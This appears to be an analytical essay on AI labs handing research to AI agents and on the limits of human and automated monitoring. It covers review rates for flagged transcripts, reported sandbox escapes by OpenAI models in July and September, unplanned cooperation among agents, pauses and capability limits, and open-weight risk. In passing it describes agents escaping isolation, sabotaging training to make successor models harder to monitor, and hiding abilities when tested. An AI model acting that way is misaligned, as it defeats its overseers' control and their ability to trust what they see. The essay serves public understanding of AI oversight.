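OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects current methods of auditing alignment to degrade further. In an essay published on 22 November, he warned that AI-driven research could produce a surge of advances "as soon as 2027" in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. He thinks AI will also help with alignment and monitoring, but probably not fast enough to match the full acceleration, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*.

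This is more pessimistic than OpenAI's August statement, but both could be right. A model that searches a sandbox for holes gets a clear result when it breaks out. Research into what a model is trying to do rarely has such a clear test of success, so automated researchers may make much slower progress on it.

### More agents, fewer human decisions

Pistillo and colleagues use "handoff" to mean the gradual transfer of AI research to AI agents, including the work, its review and eventually the decisions. In August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time. By November, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent labour for every human workday.

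People can review very few transcripts. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 a week, and staff read about 50 of those. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people review at most about one in a million of all transcripts, flagged or not.

People don't need to read harmless transcripts, so that share is not alarming in itself. The share of flagged cases that people read matters more, and it seems to be falling. Anthropic's February report on Claude Opus 4.6 gave figures of about 10,000 flags a week and about 20 transcripts read in full, or 1 in 500. The newer figures give 1 in 2,000. Much of the rise in flags may come from wider monitoring, which would be an improvement. But automated filters now settle a larger share of the cases, so if they wrongly dismiss some kind of misbehaviour, people are less likely to notice.

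Keeping people involved also slows the work. Anthropic reports that Claude spends about 80 per cent of its session time waiting for human input, so removing the wait could make sessions up to five times as fast (1 ÷ 0.2).

For now, people still set the overall direction and decide whether to train or release a model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* describes humans as central to AI development but estimates that agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23 per cent in March. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and a person's only meaningful role was to set the direction.

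Better monitors may not make it safe to let AI agents make decisions. A monitor can recognise an attack on a server, but it would have much more trouble spotting an agent that favours a line of research because it leads to models that are harder to monitor, since there might also be good reasons to pursue it. Pistillo and colleagues worry that misaligned agents could pass their faults to the models they help to train, and that the faults would compound over several generations. The real incidents they cite alongside this warning are attempted break-ins, not sabotaged training.

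### Fixing faults and buying time

Developers can learn from each failure. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote in July that careful measurement and "an engineering mentality" were part of the answer to problems with long-running models. thezvi replied that this can work only if developers use failures to find the underlying problem. The evidence since then fits both views. OpenAI noticed the September escape far sooner than the July one, but its isolation had failed again.

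Repairs also tend to address abilities that models have already shown. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki tracks the logarithm of perplexity, where lower is better. It fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerged below 0.8. He stresses that nobody could predict that they would appear at those levels. He expects more abilities to emerge between 0.68 and 0.7, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

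Safeguards don't have to work for ever to be worthwhile. If they hold the risk down for a few years, researchers may find better ways to align models in the meantime. Take a risk of catastrophe of 5 per cent a year without safeguards and 1 per cent with them. Over three years, the safeguards would cut the total from about 14 per cent to 3 per cent. If they weakened as models improved, so that the yearly risk rose from 1 to 3 to 5 per cent, the total would be

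*1 − 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.95 ≈ 0.088*

or about 9 per cent, and roughly half of the benefit would be gone. These rates are invented, but they show why a safeguard's first year can be a poor guide to how much time it buys.

The time is also useful only if alignment research gains on capabilities. OpenAI's documented effort on safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any of its major research areas. But the median researcher's daily use of agents, valued at list prices, rose by 62 per cent between September and October alone. The figures are hard to compare, because the first measures people's working weeks and the second measures computing, and one month is too short to establish a trend. Still, they suggest that the work needing oversight may be growing much faster than human effort on safety.

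### Whether developers will slow down

A developer can delay work until its safeguards catch up, as OpenAI did several times in 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August because its own framework required this when it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. So OpenAI followed at least one written rule when doing so was inconvenient. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

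In late September, OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent in completing tasks. The company had to weigh this persistence against unauthorised behaviour, and its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after announcing the delay.

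The newer model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. The delay may therefore have prevented a decline, but there is little sign that it improved alignment. thezvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects the tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow.

OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 11 days and two weeks, and both followed incidents. They are good evidence that the company will accept some delay, but much weaker evidence that it would stop for a year over a danger that had not yet caused visible harm.

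In February, Anthropic dropped its formal pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards, and it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). The commitment therefore no longer applies in a close race, when a company is most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic has since delayed the pretraining of a recent model to strengthen safety, however, and a spokesperson told Axios that it could slow down or hold back a model even if that put the company at a disadvantage.

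Both companies have therefore sometimes shown more restraint than anyone could force them to, but they can change their minds. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can reject its advice, subject to oversight by a board committee. John Strand, who owns a security company, doubts that frontier developers can police themselves. He says in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* that they had warned everyone else about the need for safeguards more than a year earlier and "didn't do it themselves".

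Some staff are discussing a compromise in which the companies would stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally. This would make misuse by outsiders harder but do little to prevent loss of control, since the Hugging Face attack and the September escape both began inside OpenAI. Anthropic's spokesperson similarly said that keeping a model secret does not make it safe.

A shared rule would reduce the competitive disadvantage of being careful. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the September pause had "a real competitive cost" and that the company has to make such decisions without knowing whether others follow comparable standards. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including Pachocki and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for regulating the pace of development.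 According to Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, cited by Infobae, the signatories don't want a pause now but want the option of one if necessary.

OpenAI's proposed capability limits would be such a rule, but Pachocki, its chief scientist, has not specified what developers must achieve before exceeding a limit, how to measure this or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

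Perplexity can miss a lot of progress. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little on this measure although they came almost three years apart, because most of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training. A perplexity limit just beyond GPT-4's level might have allowed nearly all of that progress. Pachocki would combine perplexity with other measurements, and how well the limits worked would depend heavily on which ones.

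### When only some developers succeed

Even a developer with perfect safeguards controls only its own share of the risk. Imagine five developers, four with a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year and one with a 5 per cent chance. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is

*1 − 0.999⁴ × 0.95 ≈ 0.054*

or 5.4 per cent. If the four careful developers eliminated their own risk completely, the total would fall only to 5 per cent. Halving the risk at the fifth would bring it down to 2.9 per cent.

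The example is too pessimistic if the careless developer has much weaker models. Training at the frontier takes a great deal of computing, and Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). But developers short of computing power have less to spare for monitoring. If they devoted the 20 per cent that OpenAI estimates to monitoring, they might fall further behind.

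A technical lead may not last long. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* estimates that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. If that lag holds, they will match GPT-6 Astra's September 2026 capabilities between December 2026 and September 2027. Nick Mo, who runs a security company, told Infosecurity Magazine in August that open-weight models already had similar capabilities, which is hard to reconcile with that estimate.

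Once a model's weights are public, its developer can't monitor every copy or shut them all down. Anyone who runs the model must supply any sandbox or monitor themselves, and can retrain the model to remove its refusals. The *Singapore Consensus* describes careful filtering of training data as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release. It also warns against relying on prevention alone, and treats society's resilience to failures and misuse as a separate area of research.

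Open-weight models have advantages too. Hugging Face needed one to analyse the July attack after commercial models refused. An open-weight agent running on someone's own computer would also lack the access that a frontier developer's internal agents have, so it would need to gain more access before it could interfere with the training of more powerful models.

The leading developers could use their head start to protect other organisations. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which advanced AI may give defenders an advantage. OpenAI thinks frontier cyber capabilities are unlikely to stay with a few American developers for long. If the window lasts only as long as open-weight models lag behind the frontier, organisations have 3 to 12 months to find and fix their weaknesses. Many of those weaknesses, such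 as insecure software and underfunded maintenance, have persisted for decades. Better defences would limit what another developer's agents could break into, but they would not help that developer keep control of its agents.

OpenAI wants governments to require model developers and hosting services to secure the systems they control. A rule for hosts could cover open-weight models on commercial clouds, but it would be much harder to enforce on private computers. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that it is also uncertain whether open-weight developers would accept a shared limit on capability.

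### Questions the expert reviews leave open

The *Singapore Consensus* came out of a meeting in May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face attack. Its contributors were already concerned about developers using AI to oversee AI, because people might struggle to understand and verify the oversight system. They call for ways to check such oversight but do not present the problem as solved. They also want evaluations that still work when a model recognises a test and hides its abilities or aims.

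Practices for managing groups of agents are among the least mature. The document's companion report on agents describes such groups and their supply chains as an area of ongoing research, so developers have little settled guidance on agents that cooperate in ways nobody planned, as OpenAI's did in July.

The contributors do not think research alone will be enough. They write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and accountability to adopt them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no standardised audits, which would provide some of that accountability.
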